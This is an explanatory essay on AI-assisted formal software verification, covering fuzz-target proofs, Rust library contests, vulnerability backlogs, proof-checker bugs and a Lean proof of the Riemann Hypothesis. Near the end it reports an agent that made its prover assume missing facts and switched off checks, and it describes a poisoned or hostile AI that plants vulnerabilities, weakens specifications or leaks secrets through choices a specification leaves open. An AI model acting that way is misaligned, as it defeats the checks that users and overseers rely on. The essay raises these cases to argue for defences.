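The challenges covering much of the most heavily used code, including text, vectors and iterators, are still unsolved. So are the two about concurrent code, which concern atomic types and a type for sharing data between threads. Rust also has no official formal specification, so a later decision about the rules for pointers could invalidate existing proofs. Even memory safety can be awkward to specify, because merely creating an invalid reference is undefined behaviour in Rust, and a postcondition comes too late to rule that out. Proofs that code gives correct results face a more basic problem. *Lessons Learned So Far From Verifying the Rust Standard Library (work-in-progress)* (2025),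 a report by independent contributors, finds no real consensus on what such proofs should cover.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic and Theorem announced proofs for 123 C libraries in Google's OSS-Fuzz service in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026). They avoided most of the work of writing specifications by starting from existing fuzz targets, the small test programs that feed inputs to a library. They turned each target into a theorem that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.

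The theorem covers only what the fuzz target checks. An image decoder that always returned a blank picture would satisfy it, unless the target contained an assertion about the picture. But if a target compresses its input, decompresses it and asserts that the result matches the original, the theorem covers the main property of a compression library. The guarantee is therefore close to Silver for most targets and can reach Gold where somebody has already written a useful assertion.

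The proofs concern compiled code for RISC-V, a family of processors with a fairly simple instruction set. This removes the compiler from the trusted base, as in the xv6 proof. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. They cover 239 entry points and run to about 180 million lines, with a typical proof of about 600,000, according to RBC-Ukraine. (Keles gives a total of a billion lines. That figure may include discarded attempts, since 239 proofs of typical length would come to about 143 million.)

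RBC-Ukraine also reports that the work exposed hundreds of hidden bugs. In one decompression routine, a counter could fall below zero and wrap round to a huge value, which could make the program write past the end of its memory. Another bug let a program read outside its memory if it used files in a certain order. The researchers found a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, and a logic error that let users bypass a restriction on loading files. Claude repaired bugs that blocked a proof and then verified the repaired code.

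The published accounts don't give the project's cost. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that it took a few weeks, and Anthropic's announcement credits 15 people. If all of them had worked full-time for four weeks, they would have spent 2,400 hours, or about ten hours per entry point. At $100 an hour, that is about $1,000 per entry point before model fees, which may have been substantial for so much text. This rough guess is far below the $90,000 in the worked example, partly because the specifications cost almost nothing.

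Other teams may not be able to match that figure yet, because the group included Nickolai Zeldovich, who co-wrote the xv6 proof, and Jason Gross of Theorem. Claude could not prove every target, and Anthropic is publishing specifications for some of those it could not. The 123 libraries are only about an eighth of the projects in OSS-Fuzz.

### The gap between the proved programs and the ones people run

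Each proved program is single-threaded and statically linked, meaning that it contains a copy of all the library code it uses. It runs with a fixed amount of memory on a formal model of RISC-V and Linux. Anthropic acknowledges that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM" and load them together with glibc, the usual C library on Linux. The proved programs used musl, a simpler alternative.

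A mistake in a library's C code would usually cause the same fault on any processor, so the proofs are good evidence about the source code. But they don't guarantee anything about the x86 version, which may contain different code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives the example of a function that compares two pieces of text. The musl version compiles to 14 RISC-V instructions with four branches. On the x86 processor that Leip's team studied, glibc selects a hand-optimized version with 316 instructions and 45 jumps.

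The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 began working on x86 in September 2026. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, they published what Leip believes is the first machine-checked proof about a complete run of an x86 program linked with glibc. The proof is a research preview and closes only part of the gap. It assumes one particular model of processor, allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up, and covers only single-threaded, statically linked programs.

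Zellic's separate project doesn't check Anthropic's results. Anthropic has invited outsiders to verify the 239 proofs, but apparently no one had published an independent check by mid-November 2026. Rerunning Rocq on the published files should be straightforward, if slow. But the promised files include proofs only for targets that needed no code changes, which leaves out the ones where Claude fixed a bug.

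The harder job is to check the assumptions behind the Rocq proof. Keles still considers them "huge", because somebody has to confirm that the models of the processor and of Linux are accurate. Until someone does, the result is best treated as a strong claim by a company that sells the AI model involved. Keles also wants people to name the properties proved instead of calling software "formally verified", which is good advice here.

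### Whether maintainers will accept the changes

A proof about repaired code helps users only if the library's maintainers adopt the repair. Maintainers are already struggling to keep up with the bugs AI finds. By late May 2026, they had received 1,596 reports from the earlier search with Claude Mythos Preview and merged 97 fixes, or 6%, according to Help Net Security. Some of those reports were recent, so the share has probably risen since. Proofs could help by showing that a patch removes a crash on every input, but a maintainer still has to judge whether the patch changes something users rely on.

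The proofs need not burden maintainers much, because nobody has to read 600,000 lines of Rocq and another group can store and check the proof elsewhere. Contracts are more intrusive because they sit in the source code. The Rust language team has accepted them as an experimental feature, but Cook and colleagues say they badly underestimated how long agreement would take. Even simple technical changes stalled when they hadn't consulted the right people early, and legal agreements with other institutions took months.

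The linked-list proof shows one way to avoid such disputes. VeriFast needs small changes to the code, such as a different kind of loop. The contributors make these changes in a separate copy, so the library's maintainers don't have to adopt them. A checker proves that anything the original code can do, the altered copy can do too, so the copy's safety proof also applies to the original. A file comparison then confirms that the original still matches the official library. This approach leaves the verification team with more to maintain.

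### Who keeps the proofs current

A new version of Rust comes out every six weeks and can break existing proofs. The contest's organizers regularly copy changes from the official library into their own version, where all the proofs run on every pull request. They had to make compilation about four times as fast before they could run thousands of proofs this way.

This arrangement finds broken proofs, but somebody still has to fix them. The contest pays rewards when a challenge is complete, so a winner has no financial reason to fix a proof that breaks a year later. The developer who changed the official code may not know the proof exists. The Rust Project hopes verification tools will eventually become part of ordinary development for code that needs unsafe Rust. Developers would then see a failed proof before merging a change, just as they see a failed test.

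Proofs about compiled code may need more upkeep. A new compiler version can rearrange the machine instructions even if the library's source hasn't changed, and the old proof then doesn't cover the new build. Anthropic's experience is encouraging, since Claude produced new proofs after repairing the bugs, and the company expects better models and reusable proofs to reduce the work. It would take several years of releases to find out how much remains.

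A sponsor could pay for this continuously, as Google does for fuzzing. That would probably work better than a prize for a public good, because the free-rider problem returns with every release.

### Proofs that do not connect

Galois argues that verified projects will remain "islands of trust" even if AI makes proofs abundant, because different groups rely on incompatible definitions. But proofs can connect within one carefully designed family of tools. For example, VST, a tool for verifying C programs, uses the same definition of C as the verified compiler CompCert, so a proof about the source code carries over to the compiled program.

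Suppose a photo application uses Rust's linked list and one of the image decoders that Anthropic studied. VeriFast has checked the list and Rocq has checked the decoder, but nobody can simply combine the two results into a theorem about the application. The decoder's theorem also describes a complete program that reads one file and exits, so it doesn't cover an application that calls the decoder with different settings or from several threads. A contract would be easier to reuse because it specifies what any caller must guarantee, and Kani can check that each caller does so.

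Galois proposes that every major language should have one shared formal definition, that compilers should come with proofs, and that verification tools should be built on common foundations. Verifying compiled code could achieve part of this with less work. Programs in C, Rust and other languages all end up as machine instructions, so one model of a processor can serve them all. But new projects still use separate foundations. Anthropic's proofs are in Rocq for RISC-V, while Zellic's are in Lean for x86.

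The Rust contest also gives some reason to doubt that everyone will settle on one framework. Its organizers planned to rely almost entirely on Kani but found that they needed other tools for different kinds of code. They now expect Rust to have a common notation for simple contracts and separate notations for each tool's more advanced features. Closely related tools can still share work. The Rust Foundation's *Expanding the Rust Formal Verification Ecosystem* describes how ESBMC joined the contest through a translator that grew out of a doctoral student's research on a common intermediate language.

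Galois is probably right that these gaps will make it hard to prove things about whole products, but the gaps matter less for the libraries. If libexpat can't crash on any file under 64 megabytes, the programs that use it are better off even if nobody proves anything about the rest of their code.

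## What wider verification would do for software security

The bugs that Claude's proofs exposed in libraries such as libexpat matter mainly because attackers could have used them. AI makes such flaws much easier to find, for attackers as well as defenders, but fixing them still takes people's time. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* concludes that defenders who fix flaws one at a time will lose, because an attacker needs only one that they missed. A proof rules out all flaws of a given kind, including those nobody has found.

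In October 2026, OpenAI's automated search of the Linux kernel produced 948 working exploits for about $1,279 each, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Each exploit turns limited access to a machine into full control. If developers repair one of these flaws, an attacker can find another for about the same price. Verification that ruled out the whole class of flaws would force the attacker to look for a different way in, which may cost far more.

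The argument is weaker for small, mature programs, where flaws can run out. AI tools had already helped remove hundreds of bugs from curl before Mythos searched it and found little. Repair isn't always slow, either. Galois itself cites Mozilla, which found and fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined.

Developers still have to fix bugs when they use formal verification. If a program has 50 memory errors, a proof of memory safety will fail until they have fixed all 50. Once the proof succeeds, they know that none remain, which they can't learn from patching alone. The advantage is greater for new code, because a failed proof can lead developers to fix a flaw before anybody installs the software.

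### What happened to Glasswing's findings

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos models. The company also searches open-source code itself and publishes running totals for that search (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
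| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Between these dates, the number of reports grew by about 21 a day and the number of patches by about three. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix the remaining 4,458 reported flaws. That count somewhat overstates the backlog, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, and maintainers will decide that some real bugs aren't worth fixing.

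In May Anthropic attributed the gap to limits on "the human capacity to triage, report, and design and deploy patches". Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which sends reports without human review to maintainers who opt in. This removes the bottleneck at Anthropic by shifting the checking to maintainers.

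Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck is much more critical. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, along with 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. It reports only 15 new fixes since September. But Anthropic's separate dashboard showed 421 patches in Garrity's earlier comparison, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and 629 in November, which makes 208 new patches rather than 15. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) also finds that part of the criticism misreads the figures. Garrity is still right to complain that the two records disagree.

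He also questions the 94.2% of reviewed findings that Anthropic counts as real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes bugs somebody had already reported and bugs maintainers won't fix, so it doesn't measure how many reports were useful. Of 97 serious findings from an early version of the scanner, penetration testers judged only one invalid and 11 duplicates, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). But curl's maintainer found that 19 of the 34 reports he had analysed weren't vulnerabilities (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

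These totals leave out vulnerabilities that companies find in their own software. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Outsiders can't see how many the partners have fixed.

Easier discovery of vulnerabilities has not yet led to a clear rise in attacks. VulnCheck has tracked 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and knows of two that attackers have exploited. In an August interview on the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Garrity reported that the number of exploited vulnerabilities was not growing from year to year, even though disclosures had risen considerably. So *L*, the expected losses in the cost condition, may not have risen much so far. This argument for proof depends partly on a forecast of what attackers will do with the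 same tools.

### What each level of guarantee would prevent

Anthropic's dashboard gives the type of flaw for 95 published vulnerability records, which allows a rough estimate of what each guarantee could prevent.

| Guarantee | Flaws it would exclude | Records, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Access outside a block of memory, or after the program has released it | 66 (69%) |
| No run-time errors (Silver) | Also arithmetic errors such as overflow | 68 (72%) |
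| Silver, plus proof that the program finishes within its memory | Also endless loops and runaway recursion | 70 (74%) |
| Functional correctness | Also faulty access control, cryptography and handling of untrusted text | Up to 95 |

The last row is a ceiling, because it assumes a complete specification and an accurate environment model, and ignores timing leaks and hardware faults.

Memory safety accounts for most of the total, so a team could prevent many of these flaws without deciding what its product should do. The remaining 25 flaws include four of the ten that the dashboard rates critical. Eight of the 25 are in cryptographic libraries, where published standards supply most of the specification. Fifteen of the other 17 are in software written mainly in memory-safe languages such as PHP and Go, so only a proof of some product-specific property would have ruled them out. Some of those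 properties can be stated briefly, such as "a user can never read another user's private files".

This sample is small, and it comes from one company's search of open-source projects, many of them written in C. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an analysis for people who fund security work, attributes a similar share, 70% of all security vulnerabilities, to memory-safety errors. That figure can't hold for all software, since the share in Android has fallen below 20%. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a database of weaknesses, lists 5,030 vulnerabilities in which a program did something sensitive without checking who the user was, which can happen without any memory error.

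The percentages also apply only to losses that begin with a flaw in the code. In the worked example where verification costs $90,000, it has to remove 30% of expected losses to pay for itself. If memory safety prevents 69% of the losses from code flaws, then code flaws must cause at least 43% of all losses. (This treats every flaw as equally costly.)

### Passwords, people and settings

Many attacks don't need a flaw in the code. In November 2026 somebody used stolen GitHub credentials to put password-stealing software into tens of thousands of code repositories, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). GitHub can work as specified and still accept changes from someone with the right credentials. The Indian Express reports that Mythos helped a bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Correct payment software will still send the money if a criminal tricks an employee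 into approving a payment.

Attackers have also spread malicious packages through the services that developers use to download open-source code. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* mentions two such campaigns, in September 2025 and June 2026. Requiring proofs of memory safety wouldn't exclude these packages, because a program that steals passwords can be free of memory errors.

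Unsafe settings are a more complicated case. Anthropic used Claude to examine 25 open-source projects with more than five million lines of code, and reported 493 configuration and exposure issues. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) describes 162 combinations of security settings that the software accepted without warning or explanation. In 94 of them, one setting switched off a protection. One server accepted connections from anyone, even though its administrator had configured it to require certificates, because of a conflict between two options that had existed for 21 years.

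A proof at the Silver level would not have revealed this, because nothing crashed. At the Gold level, developers could have proved that a server configured to require certificates never accepts a client without one, whatever its other settings. A proof can cover every combination of settings, which testing can't. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports a total of 3,842 security-relevant options, or about 154 per project. Even if each option could only be on or off, an average project would have about 2 × 10⁴⁶ combinations.

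Somebody still has to think of the property to verify, and many of the 493 issues didn't violate an obvious one. All 11 projects that were meant to serve only logged-in users had code that could be reached before logging in. Anthropic says these findings were not exploitable on their own. The code may also have been correct, but it didn't need to be exposed.

### Other ways to spend the money

Blocking access to exposed code can be cheaper than proving it safe. OpenSSH, a widely used program for secure remote login, let strangers reach about 4,500 lines of experimental cryptographic code even when the administrator had disabled the algorithm. At roughly $25 a line, as in the xv6 proof, verifying those lines would have cost about $112,500. OpenSSH's maintainers instead moved a check to run before the code. Their first attempt left two gaps, but the changes in version 10.6 cut the code that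 strangers can reach in a standard build by about a fifth. Blocking access protects against unknown flaws of every type in the blocked code, but it is only an option when the user doesn't need that code.

For new software, memory-safe languages are the strongest alternative to a proof of memory safety. They would have prevented most of the 66 memory errors, and Android's record shows that a large company can adopt them gradually. But they don't prevent all such errors, and at least two of the 66 were in code written in Rust. Java is also memory-safe, but the 20 November edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a memory error in OpenJDK, the software that runs many Java programs. The error was in a routine that used hand-tuned machine code for speed. Proofs could be most useful for this kind of code, because it is small and many programs rely on it.

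Sandboxing means running a program with so few privileges that an attacker who takes control of it can do little damage. It works against logic errors as well as memory errors, and nobody has to specify what the program should do. In one Anthropic benchmark, Mythos Preview turned known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits in 72% of 250 attempts, but Help Net Security points out that the test had removed the browser's sandbox, which a real attacker would also have had to get past. But the sandbox must be secure, and OpenAI's 948 kernel exploits suggest that many sandboxes that rely on Linux are not. Running unverified programs in sandboxes enforced by a small verified kernel would combine the strengths of both methods.

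Patching can fix any type of flaw in software already in use, but only once users install the patch. Although Linux developers fixed a serious kernel flaw in mid-October 2026, Ubuntu and Red Hat still listed their versions as vulnerable on 31 October, according to Hackaday. Help Net Security reports that in a survey by the EU's cybersecurity agency, 45% of IT service management providers took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. Money can speed up the work that comes before installation. Anthropic has put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, which TNW (2026) says will pay for patches, automation and designs that block whole classes of attack.

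Most teams would probably do better to start with a memory-safe language for new code, fewer exposed features and faster patching than with formal verification. No study cited here compares how much security these measures and verification gain for the same effort.

### Small, widely used code first

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends that funders who want a lower-risk project start by verifying widely used code of under 200,000 lines. Its candidates are Firecracker (50,000 lines), which isolates customers' programs on Amazon's servers, the compression library zlib (55,000), curl's library (149,000), Linux's KVM virtual-machine module (150,000) and the SQLite database (156,000). Firecracker is one of the Rust programs in which Anthropic found a memory error.

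The preference for small projects comes from an estimate that the work of proof grows with the square of a program's length. If the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years for about 10,000 lines, then a program of *n* lines takes

20 × (*n* / 10,000)² ÷ *s* person-years

where *s* is the factor by which AI speeds up the work. With a tenfold speed-up, 100,000 lines would take 200 person-years. Linux, with about 40 million lines, would take 32 million.

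The recommendation depends heavily on this formula, but the evidence for it is thin. It combines limited data on how proof effort grows with the specification and how the specification grows with the code, and its only reference for total effort is seL4. An estimate based on the AI-assisted proof of xv6 puts a proof of zlib at about 56 person-years if effort grows with the square of the code's length, but only about seven if it grows in proportion. Developers can also reduce the effort by dividing a program into parts that they can verify separately. Without AI, ten independent parts of 10,000 lines each would take 200 person-years in total, compared with 2,000 for a single program of 100,000 lines.

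Even if the formula is wrong, widely shared code is a sensible place to start, and the proofs for 123 C libraries already follow a similar strategy with a narrower guarantee. According to the analysis, verified code also needs a concrete plan for adoption. The developers of miTLS spent ten years on a verified program for encrypting internet traffic, yet few people use it, partly because software written for OpenSSL would need rewriting to work with it.

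### Old versions and unproved parts

Verified code improves security only after people replace the software they already run. The kernel flaw fixed in October 2026 dated back to Linux 4.4, released in 2016. Hackaday reported that in November 2026, attackers who had infected the websites of 178 organizations were still using tools aimed at iPhone and iPad software from 2018 to 2023. If a fifth of the people still using an old version switched to a verified one each year, about half of the original users would still have the old version after three years. For products that people rarely replace, the security benefit of a proof could take a decade or more to appear.

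Attackers can also avoid the verified part. Suppose a company's service has three flaws, in different components, that would cost an attacker $1,300, $5,000 and $20,000 to find and exploit. Verifying the first component raises the price of the cheapest attack to $5,000, and verifying the first two raises it to $20,000. Verifying only the third leaves it at $1,300, even though the proof is just as valid. If an attacker can buy an employee's password for $100, the cheapest attack still costs $100 after all three components are verified.

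## Trusting specifications and proof checkers instead of authors

Developers usually decide whether to run somebody else's code based on the author's reputation or a digital signature that links the code to an account. This fails when a criminal steals the account, as in the November 2026 attack on GitHub repositories. It also helps little with code from an AI system, which may write one function well and the next badly. A machine-checked proof lets the receiver judge the code by what it does instead of who wrote it. If a sound checker accepts the proof, the theorem is true even if the author is incompetent or dishonest.

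### From de Bruijn's criterion to proof-carrying code

Some claims are easy to check without trusting whoever made them. Anyone who doubts that 2⁶⁷ − 1 has smaller factors can multiply 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 and check the result. The mathematician Frank Nelson Cole, who published these factors in 1903, reportedly spent three years of Sundays finding them, but checking them by hand takes minutes.

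In the late 1960s, the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn developed Automath, a language for writing out whole proofs so that a computer could check them. Researchers later named a design rule after him, the de Bruijn criterion, which a proof assistant meets if it produces complete proofs that a small, independent program can check. The software that searches for proofs can then be large and unreliable, because the checker will reject faulty proofs. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes Lean as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs.

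In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee extended the idea to programs from strangers, and called the result proof-carrying code. One of their examples was a packet filter, a small program that tells an operating system which network packets to keep. It runs inside the operating system, so a faulty filter could crash the whole machine. Their method works as follows:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy. Here, a filter may read only the current packet and write only to a small scratch area.
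2. The supplier writes the filter in machine code, proves that it obeys the policy, and sends the code and the proof together.
3. The receiver goes through the code and works out what must be true for it to obey the policy. If the filter reads byte 12, and every packet has at least 64 bytes, the condition is that 12 is less than any length of at least 64.
4. A small checker tests whether the supplied proof establishes that condition.
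5. If it does, the operating system runs the filter at full speed, with no further safety checks.

The third step protects the receiver from a dishonest supplier, who could otherwise send dangerous code with a valid proof of some harmless theorem. Suppose an attacker intercepts the filter and changes 12 to 1,200. The proof would then have to show that 1,200 is less than every length of at least 64, which is false, so no valid proof exists. If the proof still works after a change, the altered filter obeys the policy, although it may keep the wrong packets.

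Necula and Lee reported that checking took one to three milliseconds per filter. Producing the proofs was the hard part, and the method never became common. Linux now accepts small programs of this kind without proofs and analyses them itself. This saves suppliers work but adds a complicated analyser to the trusted base, and researchers have exploited bugs in the analyser to take control of machines. If AI can write the proofs, Necula and Lee's approach becomes more practical.

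### What the receiver still has to trust

| Trusted part | How it could fail | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | A bug makes it accept an invalid proof | Several independent checkers, or a checker that somebody has proved correct |
| Axioms | The author assumes something false, or the very thing to be proved | A list of every axiom the proof uses |
| Specification | It is too weak, or describes the wrong thing | Review by people who know the subject, preferably before anyone writes the proof |
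| Link to the running code | The program people run differs from the one in the proof | Proofs about compiled code, or a verified compiler |

The axioms are the easiest of these to check. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that a Lean command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and that Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, uses three standard ones. Authors can also leave a placeholder where a proof should be, or have compiled code do part of the checking, which means readers have to trust the compiler too.

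The link between a proof and the running code often depends on a translator. One example from Lean is SampCert, a verified program that Amazon uses to add random noise to statistics so that they don't reveal facts about individuals. A custom translator turns the Lean version into the code that Amazon runs, so users have to trust that translator instead of Lean's compiler.

### Bugs in proof checkers

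Even small checkers have bugs. The part of Rocq that evaluates programs quickly once left too little space to number the alternatives in a data type. If a type had more than 255 alternatives, Rocq could confuse two of them, and its developers showed that this made it possible to prove a false statement. In 2013 researchers found that Rocq's rule for accepting recursive definitions led to a contradiction when they added the axiom that two statements are equal if each implies the other. (Lean also uses this axiom but handles recursion differently.) A second checker could have caught the first fault, but would miss the second if it followed the same rule.

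*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that Lean had very few such bugs for years. Then AI models became good at finding them, and in 2026 there was a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel, alternative Lean checkers and other proof assistants. Trail of Bits published the bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September of that year.

One safeguard is to run several checkers. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented the first complete alternative to Lean's official kernel, which can check all of Mathlib but runs 20% to 50% slower than the official one. A public site now compares 36 checkers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one checker is unlikely to appear in another. This is reasonable, but the risks aren't fully independent. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programmers separately wrote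 the same program, and their versions failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict.

A stronger safeguard is to prove the checker correct. Breitner, a Lean developer, first tried a checker that justified every step in set theory as it ran, but it was too slow. His later checker, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. The guarantee assumes that set theory contains no contradiction, which nearly all mathematicians believe. Someone still has to check the proof about con-leche and compile the program, so a small amount of trust is still needed.

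### Two very long proofs

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that an Anthropic research model produced a 13-million-line Lean proof in 11 days, with only occasional guidance from people. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, said the Lean proof assumes only the axioms of mathematics.

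Anyone who knows school algebra can check the formal statement of this theorem. The main mistake to look for is a missing "positive", because 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ would then be a counterexample. Mathematicians had also accepted Wiles's proof for three decades, so few needed a computer check to be convinced.

The Riemann Hypothesis, open since 1859, was a much harder test. It concerns the zeta function, which is closely linked to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. He released it in Lean and published no conventional paper explaining it. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* gives its length as 17,374,215 lines. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* quotes a footnote in which he conceded that his own summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might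 make zero sense".

One person reading 500 lines an hour would need about 17 working years to get through the code. De Millo and colleagues objected in 1979 that nobody would read program proofs, and nobody has read this one in full, so confidence in it has to come from the checkers and the statement.

The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof. The nonprofit that develops Lean endorsed this statement, which confirms that:

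- Mathlib's formal version of the hypothesis is correct.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people have found.
- The theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's version.
- Several independent checkers accept the proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the proof uses only the three standard axioms and that con-leche checked it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a machine running 64 threads. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran his checks with Claude Code, a product of the company behind the proof. That connection matters little, because other people have repeated the checks and anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can do the same.

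### What people had to check in the statement

Mathlib's version of the Riemann Hypothesis fits on one line:

if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* ≠ 1, and *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, then the real part of *s* is ½.

Small details in this line matter. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the exceptions are −2, −4, −6 and so on. If they started at 1, the list would miss −2, and the statement would be false because ζ(−2) = 0. The condition *s* ≠ 1 excludes the point where the true zeta function has no value. Functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one there.

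Other mistakes would make the theorem too easy. The best-known formula for the zeta function, 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, works only when the real part of *s* is greater than 1, and the function has no zeros there. If somebody had restricted the statement to that region, it would have been true for a long-known reason, and every checker would have accepted the proof.

The best protection here was that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published the statement in a journal article, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 16 months before the announcement, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could tailor it to the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities also put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and used two tools to compare it with the theorem in Alpöge's code. Without these checks, something in the 17 million lines could have attached the familiar name to a different statement.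 HeadTopics adds that Sutherland tested whether the proof yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which a wrong definition would probably have prevented.

The one line also depends on Mathlib's definitions of complex numbers, limits and much else. Sutherland's file of statements, which includes the hypothesis and four related theorems, contains 51,692 declarations, compared with about 1.47 million in the full proof. Mathematicians have used many of these definitions in other work, so they have a good chance of noticing errors. The joint statement covers only the classical hypothesis. Sutherland's checks also cover a version for a wider family of functions, but people need to review the wording of that theorem separately.

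In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance", but as of 4 December 2026 it was still waiting for "rigorous human understanding". The institute offers $1 million for a solution. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reports that the prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and broad acceptance by mathematicians. It also reports that one additional check was still running on 24 November and that a mathematician had drafted a 265-page guide to the proof. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team has cut the code to about 76,000 lines. If so, people may understand the argument much sooner than its original length suggests.

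Software users have less need than mathematicians to understand a proof. Few people will want to study the proof that an image decoder can't crash, as long as the proof is valid. But most software doesn't have a short specification that experts have settled in advance, as the Riemann Hypothesis does, and unlike a theorem, it may behave differently once it is compiled.

### A hostile or mistaken author

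An attacker who poisons a model's training data or compromises the service that provides the model could plant subtle vulnerabilities in everything the model writes. De Moura recommends formal specifications as the defence, because they define correct behaviour independently of the AI. A specification protects only the behaviour it covers, and a hostile author can exploit any choice it leaves open.

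Suppose a specification requires only that a program produce a 256-bit encryption key. A hostile program could choose each key from a list of 2³² keys that the attacker also has. The proof would still be valid, but the attacker would need at most 4.3 billion guesses to find a key, which is easy for a computer.

Hostile code can leak secrets through choices that a specification leaves open, even if they look harmless. If a specification only requires a routine to sort customers by surname, the routine can list 20 people called Smith in any of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. A hostile routine with access to a secret could encode 61 bits of it in its choice of order. Requiring customers with the same surname to stay in their original order would close this channel, but the routine might still leak the secret through its timing.

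A mistaken author is less dangerous than a malicious one, who can deliberately write faults that the specification misses. If a specification would catch 90% of accidental bugs, an attacker who has read it can choose a fault from the other 10%. A proof's *r*, the share of losses it removes, is therefore probably lower against an attacker than against ordinary mistakes.

The danger is greater if the same AI system also writes the specification. AI-written specifications often fail to capture what was intended even when nobody means harm, and a hostile system could weaken one on purpose. De Moura wants the verification tools to be separate from the AI that writes the code, and sees a conflict of interest if one vendor supplies both. The specification should be independent of that AI too. SafeVerify, a tool listed in Lean's package index, Reservoir, supports this separation. It checks that the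 submitted proofs in one compiled file match the required theorems in another.

An AI system could also attack the checker. Breitner has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to. Philipp's agent did make its prover assume missing facts and switch off some checks, but a receiver who controls the settings can catch that. Lean source files can also run other code while they compile, so for the Riemann Hypothesis the independent checkers used an exported file containing only the proof.

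### Which AI outputs a checker can judge

This approach suits code, proofs and some plans because people can state formally what they want from them. Suppose an AI system plans deliveries for a fleet of vans. A checker can confirm that every parcel is on exactly one van, that no van is overloaded and that every route takes less than eight hours on the given travel times. It doesn't matter how the system found the plan. But if the travel times are wrong, a route that passes the check may still take longer than eight hours.

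Most advice has no comparable specification. Whether somebody should accept a job depends on what they want from life and on facts about the employer that nobody has formalized. A checker can confirm that a forecast follows from a particular model and data, but people have to wait to find out whether it was right. An AI system's answer may also be only partly checkable. A checker could verify the arithmetic in a business plan, for example, but not the assumption that customers will like the product.

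Researchers also can't formally verify most properties of a model's own weights, as Hatfield-Dodds argues. They can prove narrow properties of small networks, for example that slight changes to a particular image won't change how the network labels it, but they can't prove that a large language model gives good answers. So although users can check a program without trusting the model that wrote it, they can't check the model's general judgement in the same way.

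*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes extending proof to what AI systems do in the world. A verifier would prove that a system meets a safety specification within a world model, or only that the probability of harm stays below a stated limit. Hatfield-Dodds objects that no such proof can show that the world model is accurate. The proposal allows for uncertainty in the model, but that helps only if the stated range includes what actually happens. The proposal therefore looks most promising for systems that engineers already model well, such as parts of an electricity grid, and much less so for harms that depend on human biology or behaviour.
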